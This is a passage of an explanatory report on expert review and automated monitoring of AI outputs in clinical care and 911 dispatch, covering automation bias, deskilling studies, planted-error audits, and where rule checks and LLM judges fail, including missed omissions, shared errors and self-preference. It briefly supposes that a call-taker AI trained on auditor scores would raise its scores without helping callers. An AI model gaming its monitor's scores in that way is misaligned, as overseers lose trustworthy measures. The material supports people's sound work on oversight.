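A reviewer who relies on AI for long enough might also lose the ability to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Sánchez reports that before the doctors routinely used AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies. After they began using AI routinely, the rate in unaided colonoscopies was 22.4%.

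A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients. But the study compared two periods, and other things besides AI may have changed between them. Later patients might have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors might have had less time for each examination. Sánchez classes before-and-after comparisons like this one as a source of hypotheses rather than proof.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

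| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors find polyps while they had it. Afterwards, they found polyps at almost the same rate as at the start, once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Their unadjusted rate was higher mainly because the three who had found polyps least often performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last period. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

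This trial has the same main weakness as the Polish study, because it also compared successive periods without a separate control group. The experienced group's results are still consistent with a fall to about 23%. Its members had also averaged only about 180 colonoscopies each with the AI, which may be too few to lose a skill built over more than 1,000.

Together, the two studies leave skill loss possible but unproven. A call centre can't assume that dispatchers would lose skill in the same way, because their work is different from searching images for polyps. It could have them handle some calls without AI and compare their results over the years. This would also give them practice for when the software fails.

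### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

The obvious defence against anchoring is to have experts decide before they see the AI's answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, research finds that this kind of "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance.

A randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, suggests that working on a case before seeing an AI's opinion can make clinicians less accurate on final diagnoses and next steps. Overall, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who used it as a second opinion after working on the case scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. But on final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second, a statistically significant difference.

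These results are compatible with the research on forcing. When the AI is usually right, as it was in this trial, a person who relies on it more will score better on average. Deciding first should help mainly when the AI is wrong, and the trial's overall scores don't separate out those cases. A hospital might reasonably have staff decide first on scans where a missed bleed could kill someone, and skip that step for routine paperwork.

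Recording a reviewer's first judgement is useful even if it doesn't change the final one. It lets a service count how often its staff change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, as Rosbach and colleagues did, and how often they change a wrong answer to a right one. Dispatchers can't stop to fill in a form during an emergency call, but a nurse auditing recorded calls could easily write down her own classification before opening the AI's.

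### Showing uncertainty, or hiding doubtful answers

If the software could detect its likely errors, it could warn the expert or hide the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested hiding predictions by giving 134 of the clinicians a version that withheld potentially harmful ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Treatment accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% when wrong predictions were visible and 62% without AI.

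Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about their original level. But clinicians withheld 42% of necessary treatments, compared with 31% when they had no AI. Some may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, though everyone had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. The causes that remained on the screen may also have come to mind more easily. For these patients, a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unnecessary one, so care could have become less safe even though overall accuracy improved.

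Clinicians who had used AI tools in their practice recovered all the accuracy they had lost to wrong predictions, while the others recovered 3 of their 12 lost points. This could mean that people learn how to handle such messages, but the experienced users were also more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations. Choosing which predictions to hide would also be harder in a real hospital, because the researchers did it by looking up the true diagnoses, which no hospital has when the patient arrives.

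The evidence for displaying confidence levels is also weak. Across the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, displaying them made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, combines colour-coded confidence signals with information about the AI's usual accuracy. It was still recruiting its 50 participants in March 2026.

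### Explanations need feedback

Explanations are probably the most popular remedy, but they are disappointing on their own. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they had no significant effect, and in the Ohio State experiment the AI's annotations did little to counter a wrong prediction. An explanation can even increase over-reliance by making a wrong answer sound well founded. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations help when they make checking the answer much easier than working out the case from scratch. A summary of an emergency call that links each statement to the moment in the recording would do this, unlike a paragraph on why the caller probably isn't seriously ill.

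*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro results and found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right. People and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when participants received both explanations and this feedback, but tended to do worse when they received explanations without feedback.

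The experiments differed in many other ways, so feedback may not be the cause, and the researchers call for direct tests. But it makes sense that reviewers need to find out when they were wrong before they can learn which explanations to believe. Seattle's dispatchers get little feedback on the callers they transfer.

### Training on AI in general and on a tool's own failures

Experts can still miss AI errors after general training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

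*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that physicians given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The result is more troubling because the physicians could have ignored the AI. But the study had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, though not enough to prevent the loss.

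Trying to change people's attitudes towards AI may help even less. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 pilot study, primed mammogram readers with different attitudes towards AI and found no significant difference in their errors.

Training on a particular tool's known failures is more promising in principle. A dispatcher who has heard five recordings in which the software mistook snoring for normal breathing knows what to listen for. Participants in grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues had a better experience when they used what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for undeserved points than when they checked every test. The workshops didn't measure whether they caught more errors that way. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends continuing training suited to each nurse's role, but it doesn't measure the effect of that training either.

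### Planted errors

A service can estimate how many AI errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. Airport security uses a similar method, with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If a hospital added 50 known errors to a month of AI reports and a reviewer caught 40, her sensitivity to those errors would be 80%.

The trials with wrong mammogram advice and false recommendations show that planted errors can measure how often reviewers miss mistakes. They didn't test whether planting errors regularly also keeps reviewers alert over months of work. It probably does, since reviewers would have something to find. But a reviewer who meets 50 errors a month may be more watchful than one who meets two, so the results would probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors when errors are rare.

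The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who notices that a report describes the wrong patient may still miss a false but plausible sentence in an otherwise correct report. And someone has to remove every planted error before it can affect care. This is easy in an audit of finished calls, but planting errors on a live emergency line is much too risky.

### A second reader who can't see the first answer

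A second expert may catch what the first one missed, as the school safety officials at Kenwood did after Omnilert's staff had forwarded the false gun alert. Ideally the second expert sees neither the AI's answer nor the first expert's, because advice from a person can mislead too. In a 2021 experiment led by Susanne Gaube, physicians received advice written by people but sometimes labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy regardless of its supposed source, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*.

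Two readers catch more errors than one, but not twice as many. If each catches 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%. The real gain is smaller because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose a fifth of the errors are so plausible that neither reader would ever notice them, and each reader catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only 79%.

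A second human reading may not be the best use of an expert's time either. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial did not measure how well an additional blind reader would catch the AI's mistakes, but it suggests that a hospital short of radiologists should save the second reader for cases where a missed error would do the most damage.

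### Limits on workload

Limits on how much one person reviews are hard to set. In the pathology experiment, experts under time pressure relied more on the AI and made larger errors after bad advice. This indirectly supports such limits, but the experiment didn't test a cap on cases per hour or a maximum shift length. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends that hospitals track overrides, near misses and signs of alert fatigue, which would at least give managers some warning that reviewers are struggling.

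However, override counts can mislead, because a falling rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that tired staff have started to approve everything. Planted errors would help to tell these apart, because a reviewer who has stopped checking will miss them. A service could also use planted errors to set a limit on cases per hour, by varying the pace and finding where reviewers begin to miss more.

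## How does expert review compare with automated monitoring?

Experts can check only a small share of what a busy AI system produces. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used software that listens to appointments and drafts the clinical notes. Although the project aimed to develop a way of checking such notes for safety, the physicians assessed only 356 of the 7,545 notes (4.7%).

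Software could have checked every note at little cost, but it is less certain that it would have found the errors. That depends on the kind of error, how much of the appointment the software has access to, and especially how precisely someone has specified what it should look for.

### How software checks an AI system

The simplest automated check is a fixed rule. For example, a hospital's prescribing software may have a list of drugs that are dangerous together. If an AI system proposes warfarin, a blood thinner, for a patient whose record shows regular aspirin use, the software finds the pair on the list and displays a warning or blocks the order. The rule works the same way at any hour, and anyone can read it to see why it was triggered. But it covers only listed pairs and recorded drugs. If the patient buys aspirin at the supermarket and nobody records it, the software won't catch the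 interaction.

A drift alarm tracks totals rather than individual cases. Suppose a call centre takes 1,000 calls a day, and its AI suggests the nurse line on 5% of them. That is about 50 suggestions a day, and chance alone would rarely push the number below 30 or above 70. An alarm set at 70 would go off on most days if the rate rose to 8%. It would not go off if the software began suggesting the nurse line for the wrong callers while the total stayed at 50. It would also miss a system that had been wrong since its first day, because nothing would have changed.

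A related alarm measures how far a new input differs from the data developers used to build the AI. It could flag a child's head scan sent to a tool built on scans of adults. But the tool may still read an unfamiliar scan correctly, and it will misread some ordinary scans.

A confidence threshold sends a case to a person when the AI's estimate of its own accuracy falls below a set level. *Critical Insights AI*, a vendor page from Eventide Communications, describes 911 call-auditing software that marks its answers green, yellow or red to show supervisors which ones to check. The method fails when the AI is confident but wrong, and the numbers can also mean something other than what the designer intended. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, asked AI models for the probability that a clinical action was unsafe. Many gave high numbers to actions they had just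 classed as safe, apparently because they were reporting confidence in their verdict. A threshold applied to those numbers would have sent the wrong cases to a person.

The most flexible check is an AI grader, a second AI model that reads the first one's output and grades it against written criteria. Researchers usually call it an LLM judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives factual accuracy, completeness, safety and clinical appropriateness as typical criteria. An AI grader can handle wording that people writing fixed rules didn't anticipate, but it can be wrong, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

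### Rules and AI graders miss different errors

Ghafouri tested six AI graders and a set of fixed rules on the same planted errors. The test started from 193 correct runs of a simulated task in which an AI agent works in patients' records, looking up laboratory results and ordering drugs or tests. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of these runs, each with a single error. The graders and the rules both had access to the records when checking the copies.

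| Planted error | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by most of the six AI graders |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Action reported as done but never ordered | 100% | 90% |
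| Clinical value misreported | 70% | 35% |
| All 416 errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority verdict caught 97%. The wrong codes were all real codes for some other test, drug or referral, so spotting them required understanding what the task had asked for. The AI graders could do that, but they were much worse at noticing when a number in the agent's answer differed from the record. A rule can find that error by comparing the two numbers.

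Ghafouri read 40 explanations that AI graders gave for "safe" verdicts. In nine of them, the grader had acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. A service that reads only the verdicts would miss these acknowledgments.

The rules probably look better here than they would in a hospital. Ghafouri had used the same rules to select the correct runs, so they could not raise a false alarm on any of them. The errors also came one at a time, and several violated steps that the rules covered. The AI graders were fairly small, freely downloadable models, and stronger ones might do better. No clinicians took part, so the experiment does not show how either the rules or the AI graders compare with experts.

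The AI graders' accuracy depended on what information they were given. With only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they also had the agent's actions and the record, they flagged 6% to 8% of the correct runs and caught most of the errors. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made misreported values harder to catch. A hospital that gives its AI grader only a finished summary is therefore likely to get little value from it.

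Medical training didn't guarantee a safer AI grader either. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma model, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses among the planted errors. The other five AI graders, including the general-purpose Gemma, missed none.

Automated monitoring is particularly weak at catching errors of omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI graders that check clinical notes against appointment transcripts. The researchers removed one fact from some notes and added or altered something in others, then measured how often a grader scored the flawed note below the correct version, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 50%. Across eight designs, the graders scored 79% to 94% on added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. When given one note at a time, as they would be in a clinic, none of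 the eight could usefully separate notes with a missing fact from complete ones.

Omissions are a common error in notes drafted by AI. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which they made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Their explanation for why an AI grader misses omissions is that a missing fact leaves no text to examine. Rewording the grader's instructions and taking repeated votes didn't solve the problem, but it helped to have the grader list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 37% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6% of complete notes.

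The software caught only 37%, but physicians also missed most of the errors in an earlier experiment, led by Biro, that Fox and colleagues describe. The physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The tasks are too different to compare the rates directly, but the result is a reason not to assume that an expert would have found what the software missed.

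### Do AI graders agree with clinicians?

Most studies that directly compare AI graders with experts measure how often the two agree. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) made this kind of comparison prominent. It tests AI models on medical conversations, using criteria physicians wrote for what a good response to each conversation should contain. An AI grader marks each criterion as met or not met. According to *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's team reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria used to compare them.

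Google's Gemma-4-31B, a newer model, also did well on the same material. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares it with physicians on 29,511 such judgements, each made by two to five of them. The measure was macro F1, a score out of 1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

The physicians' own score is as important as the model's, because nobody can agree with all the experts if they often disagree with each other. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows this problem on a smaller scale. Afrasyab deleted half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and had four AI models respond. A safe response would acknowledge or ask about the missing information instead of giving a confident answer. The four models also graded all the responses, and two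 independent clinicians graded 50 of them without knowing which model had written each one.

The clinicians gave the same verdict on 74% of the responses. Researchers often adjust such figures for chance with Cohen's kappa (κ):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

One clinician approved 52% of the responses and the other 70%, so they would agree on about 51% by chance. They agreed on 74%, which gives a κ of (0.74 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

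The two clinicians disagreed on 26% of responses. An AI grader can match only one of them on those responses, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 87%. The best of the four AI graders, xAI's Grok 4.3, agreed with one clinician on 78% of responses and with the other on 76%, slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with each other (74%).

All four AI graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, which an agreement figure doesn't show. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 approved 17 responses that this clinician thought overconfident, and rejected only one that the clinician accepted. When all four graders approved a response, the clinician still rejected it about a quarter of the time. But there were only 50 responses, and some of the shortened questions were still answerable, so a confident reply to them may have been reasonable.

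Williams and colleagues got worse results in Rwanda. Five AI graders and six clinicians rated answers to community health workers' questions against 11 criteria, each on a five-point scale. Claude 4.1 Opus came closest to the clinicians, giving equivalent ratings on four of the 11 criteria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally too lenient and OpenAI's GPT-5 too harsh.

| Study | Measure | AI graders with clinicians | Clinicians with one another |
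|---|---|---|---|
| *MeditronFO*, on HealthBench responses | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Afrasyab | κ | 0.26 to 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Williams and colleagues | κ | 0.22 on average | 0.32 on average |

The Rwandan clinicians' average agreement was only 0.32, so the AI graders' 0.22 is less of a shortfall than it looks. But the AI graders agreed with one another (0.53) far more than with any clinician, which suggests they shared a standard that differed from the clinicians'.

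Williams and colleagues think the form of the question may explain part of the gap between their results and HealthBench's. HealthBench graders check whether a response contains a specific item, such as a drug dose, whereas graders using the Rwandan form scored broad qualities, such as agreement with medical consensus, out of five. The researchers also gave the AI graders simple instructions and no Rwandan guidelines, so a better-prepared AI grader might have come closer.

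The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, got much better agreement between an AI grader and physicians when the grader had narrow questions and more evidence. The clinic's AI assistant answers patients' questions about their operations. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,285 real exchanges between the assistant and 112 patients. Two physicians classified each exchange separately, and a third helped settle disagreements when necessary. The AI grader always checked first whether the question was within the assistant's remit, then whether the reply was adequate. It could also consult approved clinical guidance.

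The AI grader and the physicians assigned the same category, out of four, to 93.1% of exchanges (κ = 0.852). The grader flagged 322 of the 357 replies that physicians judged to be wrong and passed the other 35. It also flagged 50 of the 928 replies that physicians had accepted, half of them as incomplete or too vague.

These results are strong, and they are more useful than most because they come from real patients. But "wrong" included cases where the assistant had found nothing to say, which an AI grader should spot easily. Collaco and colleagues also ran the AI grader on finished exchanges, so they didn't test how it would affect patients in live use.

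Collaco and colleagues report that a panel of AI graders in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* checked facts in clinical summaries, another narrow task, and reached an agreement of about κ = 0.81 with a panel of physicians. By contrast, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, advise against replacing experts with AI graders for German hospital documents. Depending on the model and its instructions, their AI graders caught between 13% and 90% of the errors in letters written for cancer patients. The version that caught 90% also agreed least with the experts, probably because it flagged so much that wasn't an error.

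AI graders can be stricter than human experts. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of AI graders scored the safety of patient-facing AI systems almost a point lower, on average, than licensed clinicians did. A hospital therefore can't correct every AI grader by the same amount. It needs to compare its AI grader with its own experts on its own cases, and separately examine the errors the AI grader passes.

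### Speed, cost and consistency

Automated monitoring is much faster and cheaper than expert review. *Artificial Authority* describes an AI grader that took 22 seconds to assess a summary of a patient's records, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. In Rwanda, the most expensive AI grader cost about 12 cents per response, and a clinician cost $9.17. Software can also check an output before it reaches anyone, as the guardrail program in the g-AMIE study did for every reply to a patient. No physician could do this across thousands of simultaneous chats.

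AI graders are also more consistent than people, at least when they repeat the same task. When Williams and colleagues ran the same AI grader over the same responses three times, its verdicts agreed with an average κ of 0.90. But irrelevant changes to the input can change their verdicts. Pakull and colleagues asked AI graders to choose the better of two discharge summaries, then swapped the order of the summaries. The choice changed for 17% to 34% of the pairs, depending on the model.

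AI graders can be consistently wrong. Virtually all of them gave every response a perfect score for potential demographic bias, one of the Rwandan criteria. The clinicians saw problems in some responses, though they didn't always agree on which. Several AI graders also strongly preferred longer answers. The clinicians were biased too, favouring answers written by other clinicians.

Experts can also use local knowledge that isn't in the record, such as the long waits for ambulances ordered through Seattle's nurse line. But once someone adds such a fact to the AI grader's instructions, the grader can apply it to every call.

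### Do the checker and the AI make the same mistakes?

A second check is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the system it checks. Two AI models may make related errors because they learned from much the same text or read the same faulty transcript. If the transcription software turns "he isn't breathing" into "he is breathing", an AI that sorts calls and an AI that grades the sorting will both accept the mistake, but a person who listens to the recording may catch it.

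Adding more AI graders helps only a little. Ghafouri scored each AI grader by how much more often it flagged faulty runs than correct ones. The best grader scored 0.81, and all six together scored about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors.

There is also some evidence that AI graders favour models from their own maker. In Afrasyab's experiment, GPT-5.5 rated only 14% of its own responses as overconfident, while the other three AI graders rated 30% of them that way. Part of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 graded every model more leniently. After adjustment for this, a gap of about ten points remained, which could still be due to chance with only 50 responses. The pattern across all four companies was less likely to be due to chance (P = .04). Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that such favouritism can reinforce errors that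 related models share.

The Mayo Clinic's AI grader found 90% of the wrong replies, even though it used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the assistant it checked. A model can evidently catch many of its own mistakes when it has better evidence and a narrower question. Collaco and colleagues didn't try a different model as the grader, so nobody knows how many of the 35 missed errors came from weaknesses the grader shared with the assistant.

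Experts aren't fully independent of the AI either. The mammogram and diagnosis experiments showed that seeing the AI's answer pulls experts' judgement towards it. An expert who reads an AI grader's assessment before reading the case may end up repeating the conclusions of both the grader and the AI under review.

### Auditing emergency calls

Call centres checked samples of their work long before they had AI. Supervisors listen to recordings and mark whether the dispatcher asked the right questions and gave the right instructions. *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* (Buono, 2026) reports that national standards call for reviewing at least 2% of calls a year. APCO (2025), the professional association for emergency communications, approved a new version of the call review standard in October 2025.

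Ohio Administrative Code's *Quality Assurance (QA)/Quality Improvement (QI)* (2026) makes a similar minimum compulsory for one group of calls. Since May 2026, Ohio's centres have had to review at least 2% of the calls in which the dispatcher gave medical instructions or should have given them, and to include every shift. A centre that sampled only calls with instructions would never review a call in which the dispatcher forgot to explain CPR.

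Short-staffed supervisors in Long Beach, California, had aimed to spot-check about 2% of the city's roughly 600,000 annual calls, or about 12,000, according to Long Beach Post's *AI will soon listen to and review 911 calls in Long Beach*. In February 2026 the city was piloting CommsCoach AI, a GovWorx program that transcribes and scores every call. It rates dispatchers on professionalism, tone, follow-up questions and judgement, and the scores count towards their evaluations. Supervisors review the calls that the program flags and coach the dispatchers.

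The contract costs $68,000 a year, or about 11 cents a call. Having people review every call would cost far more. Reviewers in Nashville average 11.5 minutes per call. At that pace, reviewing 12,000 calls takes 2,300 hours, and reviewing all 600,000 would take 115,000 hours, a year's work for about 55 full-time reviewers.

The flags could still create more work than they save. If the program flagged 5% of calls, Long Beach's supervisors would have 30,000 to review, two and a half times their old target. They could raise the threshold until the number was manageable, but then the program would miss more poorly handled calls. Buono reports that around 250 other centres use the product, but that is little evidence of how many poorly handled calls it finds.

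The evidence of accuracy from Nashville is better. In *LogiDebrief*, Chen, An and colleagues (2025) describe software that the city's emergency communications department uses to review finished calls. They worked with the department's reviewers to turn its manuals into 2,215 requirements, each with the conditions under which it applies. For example, the call-taker should advise raising a limb injured by an animal bite unless the animal was a snake. As in Nashville's training software, a language model answers small questions about the conversation, and conventional logic combines the answers.

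They compared the software's review forms with those that human reviewers had completed for 1,244 real calls. A form counted as correct only if every answer on it matched. The scores below use F1, which balances missed answers against false ones. All three methods used the same model, GPT-4o.

| Method | F1 for complete forms |
|---|---|
| Model receives the whole form at once | 10.5% |
| Model also gets the manuals, worked examples and step-by-step instructions | 58.9% |
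| Model answers small questions within the 2,215 requirements | 94.3% |

As with missing facts in clinical notes, the software gives good results when it is given a long list of specific questions and poor results when it is asked generally whether the call went well. It therefore depends on experts, who had to supply the requirements. In Long Beach's program, follow-up questions may be easier to score than judgement, because nobody can write such a list for judgement.

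A high score on real calls could be misleading, because professional call-takers seldom make mistakes and a program that ticked "yes" for every item would often be right. Chen and colleagues therefore created 13,200 simulated calls in which scripted call-takers knew only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the requirements. The software scored about 94% to 95% on those calls too. Language models generated the simulated calls, so they were probably tidier than real ones.

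The software reportedly saved about 312 hours, or 11 minutes for each of 1,701 calls. But human reviewers also went through 1,244 of those calls, so the department hadn't yet saved any time on most of them. Speed was a clearer gain, because the software took less than 30 seconds per call and dispatchers could get feedback while they still remembered the conversation.

Long Beach and Nashville use AI to audit people, the reverse of having experts check AI. The same calculations about what share of calls can be reviewed apply to checking AI, and so does the method. For example, a dispatcher and an AI call-taker must both ask whether a patient is breathing, and the same software could check both.

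A dispatcher probably has different weaknesses from an AI auditor, but an AI call-taker may share some of the auditor's. Dispatchers can dispute a bad score, as Nashville's trainees do, and some disputes reveal a fault in the auditing software. An AI call-taker wouldn't dispute its scores, so someone else would have to look for unfair flags. If developers use the auditor's scores to train the call-taker, the scores will rise whether or not callers get better help. Experts would then need to reserve some calls to judge themselves, without seeing the scores.

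### What happens to 50 errors in 10,000 cases

An example with invented figures shows how expert review and automated monitoring work together. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases and makes a serious error in 50 of them. An expert who reads one of those 50 cases recognises the error 90% of the time.

A random 2% sample contains 200 cases and, on average, one error. The expert finds 0.9 errors, or about one. There is roughly a 40% chance that she finds none at all, and a manager might then wrongly conclude that the system is safe. (How large a sample has to be before a clean result means something is a separate calculation.)

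Now suppose that software checks every case, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No serious error | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| All cases | 528 | 9,472 | 10,000 |

Experts who read all 528 flagged cases confirm about 27 errors. The random sample was smaller, but even 528 random cases would have turned up only two or three errors. Reading flagged cases therefore finds about 11 times as many errors for the same effort.

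The software is useful because it discards most of the harmless cases, so errors are ten times as common in the cases left for the expert as in the full set. It can do this even though it is much less sensitive than the expert and about 94% of its flags are wrong.

A better AI grader would still raise mostly false alarms if only 50 of 10,000 cases contained errors. The Mayo Clinic's AI grader caught 90% of the assistant's wrong replies and flagged 5.4% of the acceptable ones. About 87% of its flags were correct, because more than a quarter of the replies were wrong. With 50 errors in 10,000 cases, it would flag 45 errors and about 536 harmless cases, so only 8% of its flags would be correct. Ghafouri makes a similar calculation for the strongest AI grader in that experiment: a quarter of its warnings would be right if 1% of actions were faulty, and nearly two-thirds would be right if 5% were.

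The expert may catch fewer than 90% of the errors in the cases reviewed. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught no more than about a third of the planted errors. If the expert caught 30%, reviewing the random sample would find 0.3 errors on average, and reviewing the flagged cases would find nine. Even with flagging, 41 of the 50 errors would get through, and alert fatigue could increase that number.

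The 20 errors that the software didn't flag can be found only by reading through the 9,472 unflagged cases. An expert who detects 90% of the errors in the cases she reads would have to read about 526 of these to find one error, whereas the entire flagged pile, which was only slightly larger, yielded 27. Reading unflagged cases is therefore a very inefficient way to catch individual errors.

Reading unflagged cases can still be worthwhile because it can show what the missed errors have in common. An AI grader that often misses omissions may have let through 20 cases in which something was missing. Experts who read only the flagged cases would have no reason to suspect this, since every one of those cases could look well handled. If an expert reading unflagged cases found two missing allergies in a month, she could add a check for allergies, and the software could then recheck all 9,472 cases.

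## Which cases should reach the expert, and when should the expert prevail?

An expert who reviews AI outputs corrects some errors and introduces others. Whether her review reduces errors overall depends on her skill and on how often the AI is wrong in the cases she sees, so a reviewer who improves a mediocre system can make a good one worse.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share e of cases. An expert reviews every output, corrects a share s of the errors, and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct outputs. The errors left after review are the ones she didn't correct plus the ones she introduced:

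errors after review = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces the number of errors only if this total is less than e, which simplifies to:

es > (1 − e)f

In other words, she must correct more errors than she introduces. The table shows the results when an expert with s = 0.6 and f = 0.05 reviews 10,000 outputs from each of two systems.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
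| Errors before review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors she corrects | 600 | 120 |
| Errors she introduces | 450 | 490 |
| Errors after review | 850 (8.5%) | 570 (5.7%) |

Her skill is the same in both columns. The more accurate system simply gives her fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. Review makes no difference to the total when the AI's error rate equals f ÷ (s + f), which is about 7.7% for this expert. Below that rate, she adds errors. The break-even rate varies a good deal with the reviewer:

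| | Wrongly overrides 5% | Wrongly overrides 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects 30% of errors | 14.3% | 3.2% |
| Corrects 60% of errors | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Corrects 90% of errors | 5.3% | 1.1% |

The top row is realistic, since physicians who checked AI-drafted messages caught at most about a third of the planted errors. Starting from the top left cell, cutting wrong overrides from 5% to 1% lowers the break-even rate more than tripling the share of errors the reviewer corrects would. A service whose AI is already fairly accurate may therefore gain more by teaching reviewers when to leave an output alone than by teaching them to find more mistakes.

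Expert review can improve one part of an output and worsen another. In the g-AMIE study, physicians' edits made the chatbot's diagnoses worse more often than better, but the same physicians consistently removed details that the software had made up. A hospital could reasonably let reviewers make the final decision on the facts in a note, but ask them to get a second opinion before changing the diagnosis.

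The calculation treats every output as either right or wrong, and it ignores the reviewer's time and any harm to a patient who waits for her decision. It also holds s and f constant as the AI improves, which is doubtful. Better software probably makes fewer obvious errors, so those that remain are harder to notice, and people search less carefully when errors are rare. Both effects would lower s. But reviewers who learn that the system is usually right may also override it less, which would lower f. A service therefore has to measure s and f again after each major update.

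### When some errors matter more than others

The least realistic assumption for emergency work is that all errors count alike. Let H be the harm from an AI error that nobody corrects, and C the harm from a wrong override. Review then reduces harm if:

esH > (1 − e)fC

In the example with a 2% error rate, the expert corrected 120 errors and introduced 490, so review is worthwhile if an AI error is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong override. Suppose each output is a suggestion to send a caller to a nurse line. An uncorrected error leaves a seriously ill person waiting, while a wrong override sends an ambulance to someone with a sore throat. Most people would consider the first far more than four times as harmful, and would want the review even though it nearly triples the number of errors.

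Now suppose the AI recommends an ambulance and the dispatcher can downgrade the caller to the nurse line. An AI error here sends an ambulance unnecessarily, but someone could die if the dispatcher wrongly downgrades the call. If a wrong downgrade does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary ambulance, the same dispatcher (s = 0.6, f = 0.05) reduces harm only if the AI is wrong in more than about 45% of its ambulance recommendations.

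There is an argument for giving experts more authority to upgrade a response than to downgrade it. A dispatcher could upgrade any response on her own judgement, but need a colleague's agreement to downgrade one against the AI's advice. The argument is weaker where vehicles are scarce, because an unnecessary upgrade does more harm there.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

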